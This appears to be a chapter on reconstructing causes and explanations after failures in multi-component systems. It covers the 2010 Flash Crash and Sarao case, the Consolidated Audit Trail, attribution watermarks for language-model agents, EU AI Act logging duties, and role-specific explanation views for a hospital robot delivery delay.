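Nearly five years after the crash, CFTC (2015) charged a new suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that others misjudge supply and demand. The agency alleged that his spoofing contributed to the conditions behind the crash. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, offers to sell E-minis outnumbered offers to buy them by more than two to one by early afternoon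 on the day of the crash, and Sarao's orders were part of this imbalance.

Investigators may have missed him in 2010 because, by the time of the preliminary report, CFTC staff had concentrated on the ten largest buyers and ten largest sellers by position. A spoofer cancels most of his orders, so he can influence the market without building up a large position. CME Group had records of the cancelled orders, but they could help only if investigators selected them for examination.

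Sarao settled the CFTC's case in 2016. The CFTC reported that he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. Its *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) says he had to pay a penalty of about $25.7 million and give up $12.9 million in gains. The penalty is exactly twice the gains, so it does not measure the damage from the crash.

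Sarao's admission settled whether he had broken the law, but it is weak evidence that he caused the crash. The CFTC's expert had argued that Sarao's program contributed to the imbalance and that the imbalance contributed to the crash. The passage quoted in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* relies on what "the regulators say" for the second claim. The commentary there rightly treats the legality of his trading and its effect on the crash as separate questions. Later academic work on the order records found it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash, and that the data were consistent with the original account of a large sale in a nervous market.

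CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that futures had not caused the crash, and said that the regulators had agreed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the regulators' final report, which begins its account with a futures order. The company added that the law prevented it from releasing information about Sarao's trading, so outsiders could not check its analysis.

The dispute becomes clearer when each claim is matched to the question it answers:

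| Question | Fund company | Sarao |
|---|---|---|
| What did they do? | Sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes; undisputed | Placed orders he meant to cancel; admitted in 2016 |
| Did it cause the crash? | Probably an important part of the cause, though CME Group disagreed | Contributed to the imbalance; probably not decisive |
| Was it wrong? | CME Group called the orders "legitimate", and no rule set a minimum time for such a sale | Yes, it was illegal |

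The fund company could have been a cause without being at fault. Sarao was at fault, but his actions did not necessarily make a difference. In the hospital, the cleaning contractor would be confusing cause with fault if it answered the investigator's question "Did your robot contribute?" with "Our robot was allowed to stop there."

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of orders across all US stock exchanges. It adopted the proposal as Rule 613 in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, was fully in place in July 2024.

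According to the SEC, exchanges and brokers have to report when they receive or create an order, send it elsewhere, receive it from another firm, change it, cancel it or carry it out. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, each gives the order its own identifier, and the record of the transfer links the two identifiers. The central database follows these links from firm to firm, an approach the plan calls a "daisy chain", and assigns a single identifier to the whole chain. The firms therefore do not have to use the same identifier while trading, as long as each one reports the links correctly.

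The trail would have made much of the work on shares in 2010 easier, but it covers shares and listed options, not futures. If the same crash happened again, the E-mini sale at the start of the agencies' account would still be in a different set of records. The trail also records the orders a program sent but not the rule it followed, so investigators would have to ask the fund company about the 9% target.

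The system has also become expensive. In 2016, the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges approved a budget of over $248 million for 2025. One reason is that the trail received 154 trillion records in 2024, while the plan assumed 58 billion a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. Cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

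Some of the savings limit what investigators can learn from the trail. Since March 2026, the exchanges have been allowed to delete data older than three years, according to regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The case against Sarao began almost five years after the crash, so the evidence might have been deleted by then if the same limit had applied to the futures records.

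Privacy is the other main objection. Critics feared that one database of every investor's trades would attract hackers and government surveillance. In January 2026, the SEC ended the requirement to collect names, addresses and similar details. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades through a coded identifier, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is. This is a sensible compromise for most investigations, because investigators can usually work out what happened before they find out who was involved.

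On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the agency would repeal Rule 613, have exchanges and brokers report substantially the same data directly to it or its representative, and pay for the system with money from Congress. The SEC expects to save more than $100 million a year. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the existing system was still running in early December.

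### Options without a regulator

The hospital has no agency that can order five companies to hand over their records. It has four main options, which it can combine.

**Contractual access** is the simplest option. Each contract would state which records the company must keep, for how long, and how quickly it must provide them after an incident. It should also define an incident by something the hospital can observe, such as a timed delivery arriving late. If access depended on evidence that a component was at fault, the hospital would need the records to produce that evidence. This option does not cover companies that have no contract with the hospital.

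**A trusted third party** can examine everyone's records and publish only the conclusions. The lift company might show its demand forecasts to an independent engineer but not to the maker of the delivery robot. The third party needs enough expertise to find an influence that nobody reported, and the money and security to hold the data. Unless incidents are frequent, it makes sense to collect the records only after one happens, because a permanent collection would have some of the Consolidated Audit Trail's problems on a smaller scale.

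**Sharing summaries** requires less trust. The lift company could confirm that lift 2 was out of service from 10:03:00 without explaining why. The hospital could ask the company to deposit a tamper-evident code for the full log at the time, so that an auditor could check the summary later. However, a summary covers only what somebody asked about. The hospital would have asked about the lift, but it had no obvious reason to ask the cleaning contractor anything.

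**Contributions can be calculated without pooling the data.** Companies in a supply chain often refuse to share data even when all of them would benefit. *Identifying contributors to supply chain outcomes in a multi-echelon setting* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2023) presents a method in which every company does its calculations on its own premises. The method estimates how much each stage of production contributed to a result such as quality or delivery time. In a test on data from a real manufacturing process with several stages, it was effective at finding the source of variations in quality, compared with a method that applied Shapley values to pooled data.

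Such a method can show a manufacturer which supplier to call when quality drops. It is less suited to explaining a single failure with interacting causes. Suppose that, on days when the corridor is closed, each of the two lift problems affects one delivery in ten, independently of the other. The lift company compares deliveries using only its own records and the hospital's list of late arrivals. All deliveries with the lift in saving mode are late, compared with 10% of the others, so the company estimates that saving mode raises the chance of a delay by 90 percentage points. The cleaning contractor gets the same estimate for a blocked door.

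Both estimates are correct as averages, but neither company can tell from its own data that both problems occurred that morning and had to be fixed together.

Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, offers a way around this by letting several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing that data to one another. The companies could in principle learn whether the medicine would have been on time after a given repair, without revealing anything else. They would still have to agree on the formula beforehand, including whether a parked robot belongs in it, which is likely to be the harder part.

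Most hospitals would need only contractual access to the few important records and summaries of the rest. A third party is worth paying for when the companies are in dispute or the harm is serious.

### When only the final text survives

Language-model agents from different companies can produce a document together and leave no shared log. Even when a log exists, copying the text into an email separates the two. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding information in the text itself about which agent wrote which part.

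A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before choosing, it gives every possible token a score. The method changes these scores slightly, using a secret key that belongs to the agent:

1. The key and the preceding few tokens determine a shuffled order of the vocabulary.
2. The agent's key also determines a pattern that makes some positions in this order slightly more likely and others slightly less likely.
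3. The model chooses its next token from the adjusted scores. The text still reads normally, but over many tokens it leans towards the agent's pattern.
4. Later, an auditor who has all the keys checks how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern.

For the last step, the auditor gives each token j a value xⱼ(a) for how well it fits agent a, and averages the values over a window of w tokens:

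f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) / w

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that passage. A marked change in its lead over the others suggests that a different agent has taken over. The auditor does not need anyone's logs, so the companies only have to trust the auditor with their keys.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that received the text without any hidden signal managed 19–32%, not much better than guessing, but they are weak competitors. A statistical method that compared each passage with examples of the agents' writing got 73–77% right without a signal. Existing watermarking methods also hide a signal in the choice of words. The better of the two tested reached 79–84% when each agent had its own key, two to seven percentage points below the new method. The new method was much more accurate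 than the other watermarks at reconstructing which agent followed which.

Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered names help a judge find the agent responsible for a failure. They removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs.

| How the judge reads the log | Names present | Names removed | Names recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54% | 4% | 24% |
| Step by step | 35% | 0% | 22% |
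| By halves | 44% | 0% | 22% |

The very low scores in the middle column are unsurprising, because a judge can hardly identify the right agent from a log without names. Adding the recovered names restored roughly half of the original accuracy in identifying the agent, but improved accuracy in finding the exact step by only one to four percentage points.

The tests are also easier than the situation in the paper's title. The texts were the agents' messages joined together, with each agent's own words intact. In many teams, one agent reads the others' contributions and writes the final answer, so the hidden signal would probably identify that agent as the author of everything, even if another agent had supplied the mistake. Nian and colleagues say that heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal, and that their method does not deal with agents that suppress or forge it.

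Every agent also has to add the signal as it writes. A company that rents its language model from another provider usually cannot adjust the model's scores itself, so the provider would have to offer this as a service. Companies willing to cooperate that far could instead record an identifier with each message, which would take less work and be more accurate. The signal is worth considering as a supplement for text likely to be separated from its log.

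### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes several duties to record and explain, most of them for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include AI used in areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

| Duty in the AI Act | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Makers of high-risk systems | The system can automatically record events relevant to risks and to monitoring its operation |
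| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Makers and organisations using the systems | Each keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Makers | They report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Organisations using certain high-risk systems | They explain the system's role in a decision to a person whom it significantly affects |

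The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so the logging and retention duties do not yet bind anyone in December 2026. The articles on incident reporting and explanations are in a different part of the Act, but they depend on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so they have little practical effect until the new dates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

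Even if the duties applied, they would be of limited use to the hospital. Lifts are among the regulated products, but an energy-saving forecast is probably not a safety component, and medicine arriving late may not count as a serious incident. The right to an explanation belongs to a person affected by a decision, not to another company that wants to know why a lift did not come. Authorities can demand logs from the maker of a high-risk system, but the Act gives the makers of neighbouring systems no such right.

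Article 25 comes closer. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. This could help a robot maker that buys its navigation software from another company, but it does not apply between the makers of a delivery robot and a cleaning robot that only share a corridor.

Vehicles have more specific requirements in countries that have adopted United Nations rules. UN Regulation 157 has allowed automated lane-keeping systems to be approved since January 2021. The car must record each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, makes an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, with the date and the time to within a second. These records are mainly useful for establishing whether the driver or the car was in control.

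Regulation 160 covers event data recorders, which store details such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. The EU has required these recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Largely for privacy reasons, the regulation does not require them to record the date, time or location of the crash. Investigators therefore need other evidence to align recordings from two cars, such as the moment the cars collided. This evidence is not available for a traffic jam without a collision. The United States has not joined the agreement behind these regulations, so they would not have applied to the three robotaxis in Austin.

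None of these European or UN duties requires companies to make their records joinable, whether by a shared identifier, clocks that agree across companies or a common format for events. Two companies can therefore comply fully and still produce logs that nobody can match. The Consolidated Audit Trail shows that a law can impose such requirements, at least in an industry with one regulator and a common idea of what an order is. Elsewhere, the companies have to agree on these requirements themselves, and the hospital's best opportunity to do so is when it next signs a contract.

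## Preparing explanation views for operators, developers and maintainers

The investigation of the late delivery produces a joined trace and three minimal repair sets. An operator with ten minutes left cannot use these results, while a robot developer needs one part of them in much more detail. Preparing a view therefore mostly means leaving things out, and a view can mislead its reader even if every sentence in it is true.

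### From causal analysis to view

An investigator can build a view in six steps:

1. Fix the role and the question. "Will the medicine be on time?" and "Why did the robot wait so long at lift 2?" need different records.
2. Choose the level of abstraction. "Lift 2 is unavailable", "lift 2 is in saving mode" and "record 811 changed the mode after a forecast" can all describe the same event.
3. Select the events. Start with those in a minimal repair set, add the ones that connect them to the outcome, and drop what the reader already knows.
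4. Choose the contrast, meaning the outcome or action the reader expected instead.
5. State confidence and gaps. The views below call a statement "recorded" if a component logged it and "inferred" if someone worked it out from records and a rule. A third label, "tested", would be for statements that a replay supports.
6. Link each statement to its records, so that a doubtful reader can check it.

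For the operator's view, the hospital has to settle the first four steps beforehand, because nobody has time for a causal analysis at 10:05.

The third step has a compact formal version. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, use a framework in which the reader has a model M of how the system works and beliefs B about the situation, but cannot account for some event T. An explanation X is whatever has to be added so that T follows:

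M, B + X ⊨ T

The robot's developer knows how the route planner works, so an explanation for them can be as short as "the corridor was closed". A maintainer may also need to know that the robot replans only after giving up on a lift. The hospital can only guess what a reader knows, so it is safer to put facts the reader probably knows behind a link than to delete them.

*Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a research manifesto, adds that an explanation should indicate what the reader can do. It also raises the question of when to retire an outdated explanation. In a live view, "lift 2 is unavailable" becomes harmful once the lift is back in service.

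### Three levels of explanation for one agent

The second and third steps are easiest to automate when a component's program has a structure that people can follow. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, for example, is a program that stores beliefs (information about its surroundings), desires or goals (states it should bring about) and intentions (the plans it is carrying out). If the delivery robot were built this way, it might have had the belief "corridor closed", the goal "deliver by 10:15" and the intention "go by lift 2".

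In *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (2023), Yan, Burattini and colleagues proposed generating several accounts of a BDI agent from a single log. They worked out the details in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (2025).

| Level | Intended reader | Contents | What it might show for the delivery robot |
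|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | Each step of the program's reasoning, in the terms of its programming language | The possible plans, and the condition for using each |
| Design | Software designer | Beliefs, goals, intentions and actions | New intention: go by lift 2 |
| Domain | User or domain expert | Events from the system's requirements | The robot planned a route by lift 2 because the corridor was closed |

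An example is a household robot that fetches beer but refuses once its owner has exceeded a daily limit. One refusal takes twelve entries at the implementation level and three at the domain level: the request, the failed check of the limit, and the refusal.

Each level has its own set of events and two functions. The explanation function ρ gives the events at the same level that explain a given event. The mapping function, written m here, gives the lower-level events behind it. For example:

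m(new intention) = {plan selected, intention created}

m(action executed) = {intention created, action triggered, action finished}

The tool adds a design event when it finds all of a pattern's events in the log in the right order, even if other events come between them.

Yan and colleagues also require the levels to agree. If A explains B at the upper level, then every event behind A must help to explain every event behind B:

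if A ∈ ρ(B), a ∈ m(A) and b ∈ m(B), then a ∈ ρ(b)

An upper level may therefore leave out causes but may not add any. The paper's sample definitions don't quite follow this rule. At the design level, a new intention explains an action, and the selection of a plan is one of the events that led to that intention. At the implementation level, only the creation of a goal explains the same action. A reader who switches levels would get a different explanation, which the rule is meant to prevent.

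The mapping loses information even when it is consistent. It drops internal actions, such as composing a message, and usually the conditions attached to each plan. In one test, Yan and colleagues introduced a bug that stopped the household robot from registering a beer delivery, so it ordered more. The implementation level showed that the robot had selected the plan for an empty fridge. The design level would show a new intention and the plan's label, so a designer might see the second order but not why the program placed it.

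The tool covers only the lower two levels, because someone has to write the domain events and their causes for each application. It can't answer "why not?" questions, and it reports which action failed but not why. It also describes one agent at a time, so users have to line up the accounts of several agents themselves. Yan and colleagues had not yet tested it with users.

The later paper *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Yan, Burattini and colleagues, extends explanations beyond single agents to the shared environment, the interactions and the organisation's rules. In its example, several companies building a house finish late. The domain-level explanation is that laying the floors took longer than expected. The implementation level shows a deadline of 20 February, completion on 25 February and a signal that the company had not met its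 obligation. With an environment in the model, the door of lift 2 could have its own events, and a parked robot could appear among them. But the proposal requires a logging component in every agent and shared object, all on one software platform, and the hospital's five companies are unlikely to agree to that.

The same levels might also suit other kinds of agent. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) suggests mapping the logs of language-model agents to beliefs, goals and intentions. A language model does not store these separately, so they would have to be inferred from its text, which is much weaker evidence than a log entry that records them directly.

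### Shortening an answer with a contrast

For BDI agents, the contrast in a question can determine much of what the explanation includes. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the contrast as a filter that removes every goal both options serve and every condition on earlier steps. Suppose an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent's settings rank kitchen coffee above shop coffee. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts remain: it has a card, and its settings rank using that card higher.

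Across 1,000 randomly generated agents, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly the same once the full answers had more than ten parts. If the user does not name an alternative, the method keeps every part relevant to at least one possible alternative, which makes the answer longer.

Winikoff also analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. Those who got contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who got full ones, with median scores of about 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 compared with 3.0 to 3.2. But when participants saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

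The filter can remove the reason a reader wants, as one of the scenarios where people preferred the full version shows. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation contrasted this with tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. A reader who had expected the robot to wait would want to know that. It is safer to let users name the alternative, or to show them the assumed one so they can change it.

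### Fitting the wording to the person

*Personalized causal explanations of a robot’s behavior* goes further and adapts the wording as well as the content. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot’s behavior* (2025) describes a robot for a retirement home that answers questions in these steps:

1. While running, the robot logs each event together with the conditions in its program that triggered it.
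2. When someone asks a question, a trained classifier identifies the event in question and guesses whether the person is a resident, a relative or a technician.
3. The system finds the latest matching entry and turns it into a sentence, using a dictionary of fixed phrases.
4. A language model with 8 billion parameters rewrites the sentence to suit the role and the question.

Thirty people, mostly staff of a university electronics department, compared four versions of each answer on behalf of an imagined resident, relative or technician. They chose the version that used both the role and the question 72% of the time. In a separate test, they wrote questions in each role, and the classifier identified the role correctly for 76 of the 90 questions.

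The fixed phrases are supposed to keep the answers factually correct, but the rewriting introduced errors that participants did not penalise. In one case, the log showed that a resident had not ordered any food, but all 30 participants chose an answer telling his child that he "had not eaten yet". In another, 26 of 30 chose an answer in which the robot might remind the father about his medication, which was not in the log. The participants were judging how well the answers suited the role, so their preferences are not evidence that the answers were true.

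The hospital does not need to guess roles, because its staff log in. A wrong guess could also reveal private information, and the paper suggests electronic badges as a safeguard.

### The operator's view at 10:05

This view assumes that the lift controller sends its mode to the scheduler, as the hospital requires for operators, but that the door has no sensor yet. It uses no events after 10:05:00.

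| What the operator sees | Basis | Records |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine due at 10:15 may be late. | Inferred | Scheduler, 10:00:00; the two records below |
| The robot has waited one minute for lift 2, which is in saving mode. | Recorded | Robot, 10:04:00; lift controller, 811 |
| Unknown: when lift 2 will be back in service, and whether its door is clear. | Gap | None |
| Send a porter now to arrive at about 10:13. The latest time to send one is 10:07. | Inferred | Usual walking time of eight minutes |

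The screen would show only the first column and link to the rest. The assumed contrast is with a robot whose lift is on its way.

The view omits the lift controller's timestamps because its clock is 90 seconds fast. The controller recorded receiving the robot's request at 10:05:31, so the operator would have seen a timestamp half a minute ahead of the current time.

The operator's live view leaves out the corridor closure and the demand forecast because the operator doesn't need either to decide about the porter. The cleaning robot was already at the door, but without a sensor or a report from the contractor, the view can only list the door's status as unknown. If someone later adds the blocked door to this view, the operator will appear to have ignored information that was never on the screen. The hospital should therefore store each live view exactly as it was shown.

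### The developer's view of the robot's wait

A week later, a developer at the robot company asks why the robot waited at lift 2 until 10:09 and did not leave sooner.

| Time | Event | Inputs and settings | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01:30 | Robot plans a route by lift 2 | Corridor closed; lift 2 in service | Recorded |
| 10:04:00 | Robot requests lift 2 | Waiting limit: five minutes | Recorded |
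| 10:04:01 | Lift controller receives the request | Lift 2 already in saving mode | Recorded; order inferred from sequence numbers |
| 10:09:00 | Robot gives up and replans | Waiting limit reached | Recorded |
| 10:29:00 | Robot arrives by the far lift | Journey of 20 minutes from lift 2 | Recorded |
| Gap | | No estimate for the far lift at 10:01:30; no robot record of the lift door | |

The route choice was reasonable given its inputs, since lift 2 did not go into saving mode until a minute and a half later. Judging by the last event, the waiting limit is probably not the right thing to change. If the journey by the far lift always takes 20 minutes, a robot that left at 10:04 would still have arrived at 10:24.

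This view leaves out the scheduler's check, the option of a porter, the cleaning robot and all other deliveries.

### The maintainer's view of a month

The hospital's maintainer wants to know how often lift modes, parked robots and corridor closures combine to delay a delivery. Suppose the hospital made 950 timed deliveries that month and used no porters.

| Conditions during the delivery | Deliveries | Late | What would have prevented the delays |
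|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor open | 850 | 0 | |
| Corridor closed, lift in service, door clear | 81 | 0 | |
| Corridor closed, lift in saving mode | 9 | 9 | Lift in service |
| Corridor closed, robot parked at lift door | 9 | 9 | Clear door |
| Corridor closed, lift in saving mode and robot parked at its door | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Gap: no position data for beds and trolleys, which can also block a door | | | |

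The conditions and counts come from the door controller, the lift controller, the scheduler and the contractor's position data. Each count links to its list of deliveries. The last column is inferred from the rule that a robot needs either the corridor or an in-service lift with a clear door.

Keeping lifts in service during closures would have prevented 9 of the 19 delays, and so would keeping robots away from lift doors. Doing both would have prevented all 19. Keeping the corridor open would also have prevented all 19, if the reason for closing it allowed that.

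The late delivery in the example is the only case in the fifth row. Fixing either lift problem alone would have prevented nearly half of the month's delays, but someone who had investigated only that delivery might think it pointless to fix one without the other.

The table leaves out the porters, the robots' waiting limits and the forecasts behind the lift modes. A maintainer who relied on it alone might conclude that every improvement requires an agreement with another company. The operator's view shows that the hospital could also send its own staff.

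A developer could make a more expensive mistake. The developer's view shows a lift in saving mode and a robot that waited for it in vain, so the robot company might build a command that wakes a lift for timed deliveries. That command would not have saved this delivery, because the cleaning robot would still have been blocking the door. The developer could have seen this in the fifth row of the maintainer's table, which links to the delivery.

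### Templates, diagrams, queries and generated text

The same selection of events can reach the reader in several forms.

| Form | Works well for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Urgent, foreseeable situations | Nothing to say about a situation nobody wrote a template for |
| Diagram | Events that overlap or only matter together | Readers take an arrow to mean a cause |
| Query | Developers following up a suspicion | Users have to know what to ask |
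| Text from a language model | Unusual questions and mixed audiences | Fluent sentences that the trace does not support |

A template is a fixed sentence with blanks for names and times. Dominik and Drechsler derive these templates from specifications that engineers have already written in the form "given a situation, when something happens, then this is the result". This saves work, and they see uses for the method from design through maintenance. But the specification describes what a system should do, so an explanation based on it may be wrong if the program has a bug.

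A timeline with one row per component would be a useful diagram for the late delivery. Readers could see that the closure, saving mode and the parked robot overlapped from 10:03:30. A chain of arrows would suit this case less well, because neither lift problem led to the other.

Queries can work even when components have learned their behaviour. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams of agents that were trained by trial and error and act without a central controller. Their method summarises the order of tasks and which agents cooperate, then answers "when", "why not" and "what" questions about particular agents. In user studies, people with these explanations correctly answered significantly more questions about the teams.

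With learned behaviour, researchers can also measure how much a summary leaves out. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran their explanations as strategies in place of the original program and achieved 93% of its performance. Participants in a 31-person study also found the explanations clear and useful. The 93% is an average, however, and a summary that works well in general may omit the rare behaviour behind a particular failure.

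Generated text is attractive when readers' knowledge varies widely. The people who build workflows from language-model agents now have very different technical backgrounds. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners for *XAgen* and found that existing debugging tools did not match their needs. A language model can also choose what to investigate, as in Gyevnár and colleagues' AXIS, where it queries a simulator.

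The hospital could use a template for the operator, queries for the developer, and a table or timeline for the maintainer. A language model could add a summary for the developer and the maintainer, who have time to check it.

### Checking generated text against the trace

The check has six steps:

1. Have the language model attach record identifiers to every sentence, and reject any sentence without them.
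2. Split each sentence into separate claims.
3. Compare the component, action, object and time in each claim with the record. "Had not eaten" fails if the record is about ordering.
4. For words such as "because" and "so", look for a matching result in the causal analysis. Two records in the right order are not enough.
5. For words such as "never", "only" and "nobody", confirm that the records cover the whole period and every component concerned.
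6. Compare the complete text with the list of events and gaps that the view has to contain, and add anything missing with a template.

Suppose a language model wrote the four sentences below about the late delivery.

| Generated sentence | What the records or analysis show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot requested lift 2 at 10:04. | The robot logged the request at 10:04:00. | Keep |
| The lift ignored the request because it was saving energy. | The lift controller logged the receipt and was in saving mode. It logged no decision about the request. | Rewrite as "Lift 2 was in saving mode when the request arrived" |
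| A cleaning robot then blocked the door. | The contractor's position data show the robot there from 10:03:30, before the request. | Delete "then" and give the time |
| With the lift in service, the medicine would have been on time. | The door would still have been blocked, and the medicine would have arrived at 10:29. | Reject |

The sixth step would then add the corridor closure and the missing porter, which the text omits. Without that step, a text consisting of one true sentence could pass the check.

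A program can find missing identifiers and compare times, but a person or a second language model has to decide whether "ignored" means the same as "received while in saving mode". The second model may accept the same plausible wording that the first one produced. Before relying on such a model, the hospital should test it on sentences with deliberate errors, such as a swapped order or an invented reason, and count how many it detects.

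### When tailoring becomes selective reporting

A company can use tailored views to hide its own part in a failure without writing anything false. The choice of contrast is enough:

| Question | True answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the medicine arrive at 10:29 and not at 10:08? | The corridor was closed. |
| Why at 10:29 and not at 10:11? | Lift 2 was in saving mode, and a cleaning robot blocked its door. |
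| Why at 10:29 and not at 10:13? | The scheduler sent no porter. |

The lift company would prefer the first question, the maker of the door controller the second, and both might be happy with the third.

The usual reply is that all views should draw on one shared record. Yan and colleagues' tool, for example, generates all its levels from the same logs. A reader who suspects an omission can then open another view or follow a link to the records, and if two views contradict each other, the reader knows that at least one contains a mistake.

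This makes selective reporting easier to detect but does not prevent it, because most readers will never open the records. Before any incident, while nobody knows whom the selection will favour, the hospital should also agree with the companies on what each view must contain. Every view written after an incident should list all the minimal repair sets in a line or two, whatever the reader's role. The robot's developer would then have seen "lift 2 in service and its door clear" as a single repair, and might not have built the wake-up command.

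In a system of systems, the shared record will also have gaps, because companies keep some logs private and patients' details need protection. A view should mark a withheld entry as such and name the company that holds it. If the lift company refuses to release the inputs to its forecast, the view can show "reason for saving mode: withheld by the lift company", so that the reader at least knows whom to ask.

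## What a record can and cannot show about why a component decided

Suppose the lift company releases the inputs to its forecast after all. Its developer can then see what the network received at 10:03:00 and what it predicted, but not why it predicted low demand. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the behaviour. An explanation can be consistent with every record and still be unfaithful, and how easy this is to detect depends on how the component makes its decisions.

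### Programs with written rules

In a rule-based program or a belief-desire-intention agent, the logged rule or goal is part of what produced the action. Suppose the delivery robot's program contains the rule "after waiting five minutes for a lift, replan", and the log shows that this rule fired at 10:09:00. A developer can work out from the rule that with a limit of three minutes, the robot would have replanned at 10:07.

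A log entry reliably shows why a component decided only if the program generates the entry from the rule it executed. Programmers often write log messages by hand, and if someone later changes the condition but forgets to update the message, the log will contain an outdated reason. It is safer to log the rule's identifier and the values it tested.

Even a correct entry does not show why somebody wrote the rule. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a "ladder of intentions", in which each level causes the one below. The executed action is at the bottom, the agent's plans, intentions and priorities are in between, and the designer's intentions are at the top. A log can cover every level except the designer's intentions. The five-minute limit may come from measurements in another hospital, a customer's request or a guess. The developer would have to look for the reason in design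 documents or the program's change history, or ask whoever chose the limit.

The log also has no entry for things the program cannot represent. Nothing in the robot's program represented the door of lift 2, so the robot did not consider the blocked door and decide to ignore it.

An outsider who cannot see the program has to infer its goals from behaviour. Montese has done this for self-driving cars, using a graph of observed situations and actions. The chance that an agent in situation s takes action a and ends up in situation s′ is

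P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor is the agent's choice, and the second is how its surroundings respond. An agent's intention to fulfil a desire is then the total probability of the paths that lead to fulfilling it.

This number mixes what the agent chooses with what is possible. Suppose one robot requests a lift on 90% of its visits to the lift door, and the lift comes for half of those requests. Another requests it on 45% of its visits, and the lift always comes. Both have an intention of 0.45 to take the lift. Montese therefore adds a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it could choose all its actions. It is 0.5 for the first robot and 1 for the second, so the first is doing nearly all it can to take the lift.

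The investigator still has to supply the list of possible desires. If the cleaning robot parks at lift doors because its radio signal is strongest there, and nobody has listed a strong signal as a possible desire, the method will attribute the parking to something else.

### The lift's demand forecast

Nobody wrote the rules of a neural network. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusted until its predictions were good enough. To see what a log of its inputs and outputs leaves open, suppose the lift's network predicts the number of calls in the next half hour from two inputs, the number of recent calls and the time of day. Saving mode starts if the forecast is below 6. At 10:03:00 there had been few recent calls, and the forecast was 4. Two quite different networks could have produced this record:

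| Inputs | Network A forecasts | Network B forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number of calls, usual time | 10 | 10 |
| Few calls, usual time | 7 | 4 |
| Usual number of calls, 10:03 | 7 | 4 |
| Few calls, 10:03 (the logged case) | 4 | 4 |

In network A, the effects of the two inputs add up. With the usual number of recent calls, the forecast would have been 7, and lift 2 would have stayed in service. In network B, either input alone is enough to lower the forecast to 4, so changing only one of them would have made no difference. The log contains only the last row, which is the same for both networks.

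Feature attribution methods score how much each input contributed to an output, often using the Shapley value. For the forecast, this calculation switches the two inputs from their usual to their logged values in both possible orders and averages each input's effect. In network A, each input lowers the forecast by 3 in either order. In network B, whichever input is switched first lowers it by 6 and the other has no further effect, so each input again averages 3. The two networks get identical scores, but the developer would need to know which one made the forecast before deciding what to fix.

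Running the stored network on the other rows of the table would settle this, if the company kept the exact version. A real forecast may have dozens of inputs, so the developer can test only some of the combinations. Some of those may never occur in practice, and the network's output for them means little.

None of this explains why the network associates ten o'clock with low demand. It learned that from its training data, perhaps from months before the hospital had any robots. The morning's record doesn't cover those months. To test whether the older data is responsible, the company could retrain the network without it and see whether the forecast changes.

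### Imitating a component with a simpler model

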